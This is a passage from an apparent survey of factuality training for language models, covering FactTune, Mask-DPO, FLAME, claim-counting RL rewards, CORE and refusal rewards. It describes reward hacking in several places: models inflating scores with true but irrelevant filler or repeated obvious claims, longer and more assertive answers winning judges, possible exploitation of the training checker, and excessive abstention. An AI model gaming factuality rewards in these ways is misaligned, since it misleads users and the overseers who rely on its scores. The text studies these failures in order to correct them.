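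Yuan and colleagues blame what they call under-alignment, meaning that training barely changes the model's behaviour outside biographies. To test this, they took each word that the tuned Llama-2 wrote and checked whether the original model would have ranked it lower. Such shifts were about three times as common in biographies as in answers to open-ended questions. Under-alignment fits the small gains on open-ended questions, but it doesn't explain how Llama-3 lost 27 points on false-premise questions, since a model whose behaviour had barely changed would have scored about the same as before. Training on biographies, where every prompt deserves a direct answer, may have made the model less likely to object to a question.

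Their remedy is to add pairs about single claims. ChatGPT extracts the claims from the biographies, and the model labels each one true or false many times. If its labels vary, a correct one and an incorrect one form a pair. Adding 2,063 of these pairs recovered some of the lost accuracy, but with DPO the average stayed below the untuned model's. With three of the other four training methods, the average rose above the untuned model's.

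As Yuan and colleagues added more biography pairs, Llama-2's accuracy on short factual questions fell sharply. Outside biographies, pairs whose FActScores differed by 10 to 20 points worked better than pairs with a wider gap.

### Masking the false sentences

FactTune prefers one whole biography to another, but the preferred one usually contains some errors and the rejected one some truths. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the ones before it. The logarithm in the DPO objective is therefore a sum over sentences:

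log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = Σ log(π(s_i | x, earlier sentences) / π_ref(s_i | x, earlier sentences)).

If a preferred biography has nine true sentences and one false one, DPO trains the model to make all ten more probable. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead sums the objective's terms over only the correct sentences in the preferred answer and only the incorrect ones in the rejected answer. The rest of the objective is unchanged. A masked false sentence stays in the text, so the model still learns later true sentences with the error in their context.

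Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions. For each question, a checker called ANAH-v2 judged every sentence in 32 answers, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences formed a pair. They tested the model on 177 new questions with ANAH-v2 and also with FActScore, which wasn't used in training Mask-DPO. For comparison, they retrained FactTune on the same base model, which is useful because FactTune isn't among the five methods retrained in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. The table gives the scores as percentages.

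| Training | Checker that labelled the pairs | ANAH-v2 score | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 49.19 | 19.43 |
| FactTune | FActScore | 56.83 | 22.67 |
| DPO without masking | ANAH-v2 | 68.44 | 23.43 |
| Mask-DPO | ANAH-v2 | 77.53 | 25.56 |

Both checkers ranked the four models in the same order. If the models had mainly learned to exploit errors in the checker that labelled their pairs, FactTune should have had the highest FActScore. It scored below DPO without masking, but by less than a point, so this is modest evidence against that explanation.

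The checkers' results differ much more on the size of the gain. Mask-DPO improved by 28 points on ANAH-v2 and by 6 on FActScore. Some of this difference is expected, because ANAH-v2 counts sentences and FActScore counts claims. Gu and colleagues also treated a sentence with no facts in it as correct, which probably added to the difference, since a model can raise its ANAH-v2 score by replacing a sentence that might be wrong with one that states no facts. The counts are consistent with this explanation. After training, ANAH-v2 found 19% more correct sentences, while FActScore found almost the same number of correct claims per answer (5.90 against 5.95). Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule out that the model exploited the checker used in training.

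The Mask-DPO paper also tested its models on 183 biography prompts, although they hadn't been trained on biographies. Mask-DPO raised the FActScore from 30.29% to 39.39%. Incorrect claims fell by about half, from 31.57 to 15.24 per biography, but correct claims also fell, from 16.83 to 12.16. The retrained FactTune scored slightly lower, at 37.97%, but kept more correct claims, at 15.93 per biography.

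The original method is still used. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes building DPO pairs from the answers with the highest and lowest FActScores for each prompt, without Mask-DPO's sentence labels.

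## When the preferred model states more falsehoods: FLAME

FactTune and Mask-DPO take their preference labels from a fact check. Most alignment training uses labels for overall quality, and a model can improve by that standard while making more false claims. Lin and colleagues found this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. They designed FLAME, short for factuality-aware alignment, to reduce the false claims without making the model less helpful.

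### What standard training did to the biographies

Lin and colleagues began with a standard recipe, which they used as a baseline.

1. The model learned through SFT from 3,200 instructions that people had answered, and from 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer.
2. It then wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new instructions.
3. The same model graded every answer from 1 to 5. It did this three times, and Lin and colleagues averaged the grades.
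4. For each instruction, the answers with the highest and lowest grades became a preference pair, unless they tied. This gave 18,454 pairs for DPO.

The preferences in this experiment therefore came from a model, not people. Under the grading prompt, an answer earns up to five points for qualities such as relevance, coverage, usefulness, organisation and expert knowledge. None of the points is specifically for factual accuracy, and Lin and colleagues describe no source of evidence for the grader to consult.

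The table compares four models. The win rate is against the model from standard training, on AlpacaEval's general instructions. The other columns are averages over biographies of 183 people.

| Model | Win rate | FActScore (%) | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, shown five example biographies | Not reported | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| SFT on human answers | 27.1 | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
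| Standard training (SFT, then DPO on quality pairs) | 50.0 | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Meta's chat model | 66.2 | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 |

The judge preferred the preference-trained model to the SFT model on 72.9% of the instructions, but preference training lowered the biography score from 44.7% to 42.3%. The biographies gained 11.7 claims on average, and only 3.5 of these were correct. Meta's chat model won even more often and made the most false claims.

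Lin and colleagues blame the reward, which reduces a whole answer to one number that tends to be higher for longer and more detailed answers. After preference training, the model's answers were 64% longer on AlpacaEval and its biographies were 22% longer. In the published version of the paper, Lin and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the developer wanted. In one of their examples, the SFT model wrote a fairly short biography of the little-known Marianne McAndrew, while the preference-trained model wrote a detailed one with many errors. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of the better-known Ji Sung. If these examples are typical, the extra detail introduces more errors when the model knows little about the subject.

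The biography score had already fallen by 8.4 points during SFT, before any preference training. Lin and colleagues also scored answers to 241 AlpacaEval instructions that ask for facts, and there preference training raised the share of correct claims from 38.6% to 41.6%. On FAVA, a third set of knowledge questions, the share fell from 54.4% to 52.9%. The number of false claims per answer rose on all three sets.

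The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also never saw the biographies. It compared answers to general instructions, while a separate checker scored the biographies. The results therefore don't show that a judge would choose the one with more errors from two biographies of the same person. That would depend on whether judges notice factual errors and how much weight they give them.

### Whether people notice

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied this with 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, such as false statements, refusals of reasonable requests or grammatical mistakes. Hosking and colleagues then used a regression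 to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating.

Refusals lowered it most, and false statements lowered it much less. The regression can't show whether the raters missed the false statements or didn't mind them.

A second experiment suggests that people often miss errors. Hosking and colleagues generated new texts with hidden instructions that changed the tone. Crowdworkers marked errors in the texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them themselves. The table shows the percentage of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

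| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Of the three tones, the crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative texts and the most in the cautious texts, the reverse of what the careful check found. The cautious texts were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Hosking and colleagues also asked for simple and for complex language, so the careful check covered only about 60 texts for each of the five conditions, and its percentages are rough. But a gap as large as 2.2% against 24.6% is unlikely to be chance.

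The crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up in Wikipedia or Google, but they probably didn't have enough time to do so. The study paid them 60 pence for each pair of texts, and median earnings across its experiments were just over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took less than three minutes. The professional fact-checkers in the FActScore study needed about nine minutes for one biography.

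The crowdworkers also had trouble separating falsehood from other faults. When Hosking and colleagues showed them a text that answered a different prompt, they rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as false more often, even though being paired with the wrong prompt doesn't make an answer false. The researchers suspect that raters first form an overall impression, which then influences how they judge each error.

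Texts that sounded more assertive tended to get higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that an assertive tone raises ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident. But if it does, training a model on such ratings will make it more assertive, whether or not it becomes more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found some preliminary support for this. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality, though the two models also differed in other ways.

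*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) also provides some evidence, from a very different task in which people read explanations of how an artificial agent behaves. The errors they perceived were not significantly related to the actual errors, and invented content did not generally affect which explanation they preferred.

Ratings also depend on how researchers ask for them. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, people who had first gone through the list of errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely. A preference label given after checking the facts is therefore different evidence from one given after only reading the text.

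### Judge models, with and without a search engine

Without a search engine, a judge model can rely only on what it learned in training. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers et al., 2025) measured how much searching helps. For each prompt in a set from LongFact, GPT-4o mini wrote two answers, and the researchers added factual errors to one of them. A judge was right if it preferred the other answer, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

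GPT-4o was right 63% of the time when given a short prompt to pick the better text. Findeis and colleagues then added a fact-checking step based on SAFE. With the results of that step's web searches, GPT-4o was right 81% of the time.

A better prompt improved GPT-4o's accuracy nearly as much as search did. In ArenaHard, a widely used judging set-up, GPT-4o writes its own answer before comparing the other two. With that prompt it was right 78% of the time, and adding search raised this only to 80%. Two evaluators who both report using GPT-4o as the judge may therefore have judges that differ by 15 points in how well they detect errors.

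Human annotators did about as well as the better judges. When they picked a winner, they were right 76.83% of the time, but they called 18% of the pairs a tie. If each tie counts as half right, their accuracy is about 72%.

These pairs are probably easier to judge than biographies of obscure people. Writing its own answer first helps a judge model only if it has accurate information about the subject, and models make most of their errors about people they have little information about. Search should help more with those biographies. It made a large difference for 26 answers in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a study of question answering. Annotators judged these answers correct, although they were wrong according to the reference answers. Judge models gave them average scores between 0.291 and 0.339 with only the references, and between 0.645 and 0.780 with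 retrieved facts.

Asking a judge model about one claim at a time may also help. In a small test from *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a judge model was 94% accurate on individual facts from 50 long answers. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 63% to 81% for whole answers, because the texts and errors were different.

Judges of whole answers can also be swayed by the order in which the answers appear. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes tests in which researchers swapped the order of two long texts. Some judge models chose the same position both times, so their preferred text changed.

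### Length and citations

The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues also preferred longer texts, until the texts became repetitive. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analyzed votes on answers to research questions and found that a difference in length shifted the win rate by 21.4%. A measure of how the answers differed in content had no significant effect, though a better measure might have had one.

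Researchers often estimate the effect of length by adding it to the Bradley-Terry model. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about the scientific literature, gives a coefficient of 0.141 for length. It cites 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare two chatbots' answers, and 0.33 for Search Arena, a similar site for models that search the web. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, one extra unit of length raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 54% with a coefficient of 0.141, and to about 58% with 0.33.

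Evaluators can correct for length. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains the method of *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which fits a regression to the judge's choices:

P(model preferred to its opponent) = sigmoid(model term + instruction term + length term).

The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction without the length term. Suppose the model term is 0.1, the length term is 0.5 and the instruction term is zero. The ordinary win rate is sigmoid(0.6), or 65%, and the length-controlled one is sigmoid(0.1), or 52%, so most of the apparent advantage came from longer responses.

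The length correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, so AlpacaEval became better at predicting public votes. But voters also favour long answers and may overlook errors. The correction doesn't measure accuracy, which may differ completely between two answers of the same length. Lin and colleagues don't mention correcting their win rates for length. Because the answers were 64% longer, a corrected win rate would probably have been below 72.9%.

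Citations are as easy to see as length, and the evidence on how people treat them is mixed. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users favoured answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. But users of *SciArena* clearly preferred citations that matched the text, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* found that people marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the list of references. People seem to punish errors they can see on the page, at least when the subject is scientific research, but they would have to check another source to discover that a biography gives the wrong year of birth.

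### Whether the preferred answer is more useful

One could argue that the judges are right and the fact count is too narrow. After standard training, Llama-2's biographies contained 24.6 correct claims on average instead of 21.1, and a reader who wants to learn about someone and intends to check the details may well prefer the fuller version. Applied to these averages, F1@K also gives the preference-trained model the higher score whenever K is above about 24. Findeis and colleagues add that an annotator who judges only correctness may miss qualities, such as readability, that distinguish an excellent answer from a merely correct one.

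This is a good reason not to replace preferences with a fact count. Lin and colleagues report both. They removed FActScore's penalty for very short answers because they expected AlpacaEval to reflect a lack of detail.

But a preference is good evidence of usefulness only if the judge would still hold it after learning which claims were false. The crowdworkers found factual errors in 2.2% of the authoritative texts but missed most of the errors, and we can't tell from their ratings how they would have weighed the ones they didn't notice.

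### True biographies that taught a model to invent

In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues found that training Llama-2 7B on biographies more accurate than its own made the model worse. Such training would be a natural remedy if judges overlook errors.

Lin and colleagues used 495 people as biography subjects for training and 183 others for testing. For each person in the training set, the pretrained model wrote ten biographies without source text and ten more with relevant Wikipedia passages in its prompt. They then trained models on these biographies and tested them without passages. The claim counts are averages per biography.

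| Model | FActScore (%) | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with Wikipedia passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with passages | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on pairs from memory, labelled by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with passages to those from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

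The biographies written with passages were much more accurate than those written from memory (55.4% against 39.1%), but SFT on them produced a slightly less accurate model than SFT on the ones from memory. The gap was much larger with DPO. The model trained to prefer the more accurate biographies scored 23.5%, while the one trained on FactTune-style pairs of its own biographies scored 41.6%.

Suppose, for example, that a passage states that a little-known chemist was born in Tampere in 1931, and the model copies this into a biography. From memory, it would have written only that she was a Finnish chemist. A fact-checker would rightly approve of the version with the date and place, so the pair is labelled correctly. DPO then makes the exact date and place more probable and the vague sentence less probable. From this pair alone, the model might just memorise her birthday. But across thousands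 of such pairs, the preferred biographies all give exact dates and places, so the model also gives them when it later writes about someone new with no passage to copy from.

The counts fit this account. The DPO model made about ten more claims per biography than the model after SFT on the same kind of biography. Its correct claims fell slightly, from 13.5 to 12.7, while its incorrect claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9.

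Lin and colleagues conclude that training on facts unknown to a model is the likely cause, but their experiment doesn't isolate it. A biography written with passages may also differ from one written from memory in style, length or choice of topics, and a model can learn any of these differences through DPO. When both biographies in a pair come from the model's memory, it has fewer consistent differences to learn. A stricter test would have used biographies written with passages but kept only the facts that the model already knew. Kang and colleagues, whose concurrent work Lin and colleagues cite, also found that models hallucinate on unfamiliar questions. They proposed teaching models to decline such questions or answer them in less detail.

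The fall during SFT in the 70B experiment may have the same cause. People wrote those answers, and they knew things that Llama-2 did not. When Lin and colleagues instead trained the 70B model only on answers from its own pretrained version, its biography score was 48.5%, compared with 44.7% after SFT on the human answers. It did slightly worse on general instructions, with a win rate of 48.1% against the model trained on the human answers.

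### Training a model on what it already knows

FLAME tries to keep the benefit of human answers where facts don't matter much and to avoid their cost where facts do.

1. **Sort the instructions.** The SFT model decides whether each instruction needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. It classed 1,013 of the 3,200 training instructions as fact-seeking, such as a request for a brief history of coffee.
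2. **Change the SFT data.** For fact-seeking instructions, the pretrained model writes ten answers from memory, after seeing five similar instructions with human answers. These replace the human answer. Other instructions keep theirs.
3. **Make quality pairs.** The new SFT model writes and grades answers to the 20,000 further instructions, as in standard training.
4. **Make factuality pairs.** For fact-seeking instructions, a second reward splits each answer into claims and checks them against ten Wikipedia passages. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of supported claims form a pair. Lin and colleagues discard the pair if the two answers' quality grades differ by more than half a point, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer a much less helpful answer.
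5. **Train on both.** DPO draws equally on 18,603 quality pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs.

FLAME scored 47.9% on biographies, compared with 42.3% for standard training. It won 51.2% of the AlpacaEval comparisons between the two. The next table uses the same measures to show what each part of FLAME contributed.

| Training | Win rate | FActScore (%) | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
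| Standard SFT, quality pairs (standard training) | 50.0 | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Standard SFT, factuality pairs | 40.8 | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Standard SFT, both kinds of pair | 51.7 | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| FLAME's SFT, no pairs | 29.1 | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| FLAME's SFT, quality pairs | 50.4 | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| FLAME's SFT, both kinds of pair (FLAME) | 51.2 | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

FLAME's biographies contained slightly more correct claims than those from standard training and about a fifth fewer incorrect ones, so its higher score did not come from saying less. By contrast, the model that learned from factuality pairs alone was accurate but lost about 59% of its comparisons.

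Replacing the human answers in SFT raised the score by 4.0 points, and adding the factuality pairs raised it by another 1.6. Even in FLAME, preference training lowered the biography score, from 49.5% to 47.9%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that none of the trained models matched the pretrained model, which scored 53.1% when given five example biographies. They suggest that alignment may generally cause such a drop.

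Sorting the instructions mattered for helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues started from standard SFT and made factuality pairs from every instruction, the biography score rose slightly, from 45.0% to 46.8%, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. Checking facts is a poor way to choose between two responses to a creative instruction, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon.

Keeping the two rewards separate seems to have mattered much less. In another test, Lin and colleagues added five times the share of supported claims to the quality grade and used the total to build pairs. Training on these pairs, starting from standard SFT, gave a biography score of 45.1% and a win rate of 50.1%, almost the same as with separate rewards. The original reward's fault was therefore probably that factual accuracy had so little influence on it, not that it was a single number.

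The factuality reward agreed only weakly with human judgments. Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors it found, and the rank correlation with human error counts was 0.34. Leaving ties aside, it put two answers in the same order as people did about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reward and the FActScore checker both rely on a small Llama model and Wikipedia passages, so the final test may miss some of the same errors as the training labels.

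The 51.2% win rate supports a claim of no loss in helpfulness but doesn't show a gain, since the margin of error with 805 comparisons is about 3.5 points either way. Even the claim of no loss is now in doubt, because a later retraining reported in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* won only 37.7% of its comparisons.

The improvement also seems to be limited to long answers. Lin and colleagues tested their models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. On its main measure, the share of questions for which the model ranks the best true answer first, the standard and FLAME models both scored 30.5%, although they differed by more than five points on biographies. FLAME may have partly changed which claims the model made, and how many, when the prompt left that open. Its biography of Marianne McAndrew, for example, was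 shorter than the standard model's.

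## What a claim-counting reward teaches a model

FactTune and FLAME prepare their preference pairs before DPO begins. In online reinforcement learning, a model keeps writing new answers during training, and a program must compute a reward for each one. A biography prompt has no reference answer to compute the reward from. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta and the University of Washington, bases the reward on a count of supported claims.

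### The three terms

Their model has to write out its reasoning and then an answer. If it breaks this format, the reward is −1. Otherwise,

reward = S / (1 + T) + a × log(1 + S) + b × J.

S is the number of supported claims in the answer, and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The developers choose the weights a and b.

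The first term is close to factual precision, and the added 1 avoids dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The Meta researchers found that rewarding factuality alone can shorten answers here, as it can in DPO. The second term therefore rewards detail, with diminishing returns. Going from 10 to 20 supported claims adds 0.65 to the logarithm, and going from 50 to 60 adds 0.18.

Neither term depends on whether the claims answer the prompt. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes. The researchers added J to discourage such answers.

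The researchers counted claims with VeriScore, which checks them against Google results. The original program took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, so they built a version that takes less than five seconds.

### The published results

The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used SFT to teach it the format. The model then wrote four answers to each of about 4,000 questions. Training made an answer more probable if its reward was above the average for its group of four, and less probable if it was below.

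On 183 biography prompts, online training raised precision from 25.9% to 47.1% and supported claims from 10.3 to 14.8 per biography. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 59.8% of the prompts. DPO on pairs chosen with VeriScore reached almost the same precision, 46.6%, but with 12.1 supported claims per biography and a win rate of 48.3%. Online training's main advantages over DPO were therefore more detail and a higher win rate.

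The researchers also trained models without some of the terms. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts, including the biographies. Precision and win rate are percentages, and the claim counts are per answer.

| Reward | a | b | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| First term only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
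| First term and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| First term and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The biography result of 47.1% comes from the model in the fourth row, so the logarithm did not contribute to it. With the first term alone, supported claims rose instead of falling. The added 1 may be part of the reason, because it penalises very short answers. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 0.5, one with ten scores 0.91 and one with fifty scores 0.98. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out that the first term therefore favours more claims even when precision stays the same. But the effect is small for longer answers. At 50% precision, doubling an answer from 20 claims to 40 raises the term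 only from 0.476 to 0.488.

The model in the third row had the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The researchers found that it had inflated its score with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

Such additions can't explain the whole gain, because the main model also made about half as many unsupported claims as the original. With the original's 22.1 unsupported claims per answer, it would have needed about 47 supported claims to reach 68.1% precision, but it made only 29.0. However, the researchers used VeriScore for both training and testing, though with different underlying models, and they acknowledge that they had no human checks.

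### How filler raises the reward

Suppose a biography of Marie Curie has 20 claims, of which 10 are supported. The first term is 10/21, or 0.476. The model then adds that Curie was a person, had parents, lived in Europe, had a career and is remembered today. These five filler claims are supported but don't help someone who asked for a biography. The first term rises to 15/26, or 0.577, and precision rises from 50% to 60%, even though the biography still contains the ten unsupported claims.

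The gain of 0.101 is more than the 0.1 that the main model received for winning the judge's comparison. A model could therefore add these five claims, lose the comparison because of them, and still get a very slightly higher total reward.

In general, adding a claim raises the expected first term if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than S / (1 + T). Filler therefore raises the term most when few of the other claims are supported, as tends to happen in biographies of obscure people. If 18 of the 20 claims were supported, the same five additions would raise the term only from 0.857 to 0.885.

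Deleting five unsupported claims from the first biography would raise the term further, to 10/16 (0.625). But to do that, the model would have to recognise which claims were wrong, whereas it can write that Curie had parents without knowing anything about her.

An example answer in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* shows both kinds of change. Asked about the Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, the original model claimed that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model left out this and many other invented details, but it gave the hospital's address and founding date twice each and added that the hospital had adapted "to the needs of the city". Its answer is still better, but some of the claims add no information. The retrained models in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* also produced filler.

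### Removing obvious and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden can get a perfect FActScore by saying ten times that he is a human. To see whether a model could learn such tricks, they wrote examples of uninformative and repetitive biographies, had the open model Mistral 7B produce many more, and trained models to imitate them. The table shows the resulting FActScores, as percentages, before and after their remedy. GPT-2 is a much older and weaker model.

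| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.35 |

GPT-2 scored far higher on the ordinary factuality score when stating the obvious than Mistral did when writing normally. Repetition didn't help GPT-2 as much, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

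CORE selects claims after extraction and before checking. It weights each claim by −log P, where P is the estimated probability that the claim is true given only obvious statements, such as that the subject is a person and is famous. A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets 3.0. CORE then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another and at least a minimum share follow from the sentences they came from. At most one of the three claims about Michael Collins's role on Apollo 11 would count, whereas FActScore credited all three.

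In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then appended filler. With enough filler, the damaged biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but they never scored higher with CORE.

CORE weights a claim by how hard it is to guess, not by how much it matters. The colour of Curie's wedding outfit would get a high weight, as would many facts about immigration law in an answer about Leon Wildes. Jiang and colleagues therefore allow for an extra step in which a language model judges whether each claim is relevant. They tested CORE as a way to score finished texts, not as a training reward, and acknowledge that it may not stop every method of inflating the score.

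### When declining pays

Claim counting also affects whether a model declines to answer. A refusal contains no claims, so the first two terms of its reward are zero. A biography with one supported claim out of 20 earns 1/21, or about 0.05. The model therefore does better by attempting a biography of almost anyone, unless the judge prefers the refusal. The Leon Wildes answer admitted ignorance but still earned credit by making claims about something else.

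Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, rewarded refusals directly. They trained models on short questions with reference answers, giving +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If p is the model's chance of being right, an attempt is worth on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1.

Declining is worth 1, which is more than an attempt is worth whenever p is below two thirds. At p = 0.5, for example, an attempt is worth 0.5. The full reward also includes points for format and for supported claims in the model's reasoning, and these points can move the threshold if they differ between attempts and refusals.

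The threshold depends on how bad we consider errors to be. If a correct answer earned +1, a wrong answer −1 and declining 0, the threshold would be one half. If declining also earned −1, guessing would never be worse than declining. When Ren and colleagues tried this rule, wrong answers rose from 57.67% to 78.67% of 300 SimpleQA questions.

With the +1 for declining, wrong answers on those questions from one of their models, a small DeepSeek reasoning model, fell from 234 to 173, while refusals rose from 61 to 122. The percentages imply five correct answers both before and after, so the model became safer to consult only by declining more often. Since fewer than 3% of its attempts were right, it could have earned a higher reward by declining nearly everything.

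*KARL* (2026) explains how training can push a model to that extreme. Suppose the model attempts a question four times, answering wrongly three times and declining once. With KnowRL's rewards, the average is −0.5 and declining earns 1.5 more than that, so the model becomes more likely to decline. The same happens whenever a group of attempts contains only wrong answers and refusals, as long as refusals earn more than errors. Once the model always declines, all its rewards are equal and it stops learning. Some retrained versions of KnowRL fell into this "abstention trap." *KARL* proposes making the reward depend on an estimate of what the model knows.

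A biography is harder to treat this way because no single p describes it. A model may be sure of a politician's office and unsure of her birthplace, and the best response usually includes the office and leaves out the birthplace.

### Rewarding the absence of contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaces claim counting with a verifier model that checks the whole answer against passages from web pages. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. Training also penalises the answering model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

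The next table compares this reward with the first term of the claim-counting reward, using the earlier Curie example. It assumes that the web pages contradict all ten unsupported claims.

| Answer | S / (1 + T) | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 supported claims, 10 unsupported | 0.476 | 0 |
| The same with five filler claims added | 0.577 | 0 |
| The same with five unsupported claims deleted | 0.625 | 0 |
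| The 10 supported claims alone | 0.909 | 1 |
| One supported claim alone | 0.500 | 1 |
| A refusal | 0 | 1 |

The binary rule rewards neither filler nor detail. If each claim has a 5% chance of contradicting the pages, independently of the others, a biography with 10 claims earns the reward about 60% of the time and one with 30 claims about 21%. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model discourages very short answers. When Chen and colleagues made that penalty too weak, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell.

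With a suitable penalty, the results were good. The table compares ways of training Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model. The error rate is the percentage of biography claims that a separate checker rejected, and the win rate is the length-controlled one from AlpacaEval.

| Training | Biography error rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 54.7 |
| DPO on fact-checked pairs | 66.9 | 53.0 |
| Reward from a judge's quality rating | 80.4 | 55.0 |
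| Reward from VeriScore | 51.7 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 45.8 | 53.9 |

With the binary reward, the number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, almost entirely because the model made fewer incorrect claims. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. As with KnowRL, the model had mainly become better at choosing when to answer.

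Two details weaken the comparison with VeriScore. Chen and colleagues describe no relevance term in the VeriScore reward, so it resembles the Meta researchers' reward without J, which also lowered the win rate. Chen's team also stopped training with VeriScore after 1,000 steps, compared with about 2,000 for the binary reward, to limit the damage to other skills.

Tests of other reward variants give better evidence for the binary rule. One variant rewarded the share of claims that the web pages didn't contradict, which led the model to write true but less relevant statements. This suggests that partial credit encourages filler, whether the program counts supported claims or uncontradicted ones.

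The binary reward has a different weakness, because the verifier's instructions don't count omissions, or claims that the pages don't mention, as errors. A model could invent a childhood for an obscure chemist and still earn 1 if no page described her early life. The error rates in the table don't share this weakness, because the checker looked for support and not just a lack of contradiction.

### The judge's preference

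Counting claims doesn't determine what a biography is for, so the Meta researchers used J to restore a preference judgment to the reward. During training, the original 8-billion-parameter model writes its own answer to the question and then judges whether the answer from the model being trained is better. Adding this judgment to the first term raised the average win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points.

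That is a good reason to include J, but the win rate is not independent evidence that the answers improved, because both J and the final test use a judge model to compare the trained model's answer with the original's. Such judges can favour length and overlook errors. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a reward based on the judge's preference alone raised the error rate in biographies from 76.2% to 80.4%.

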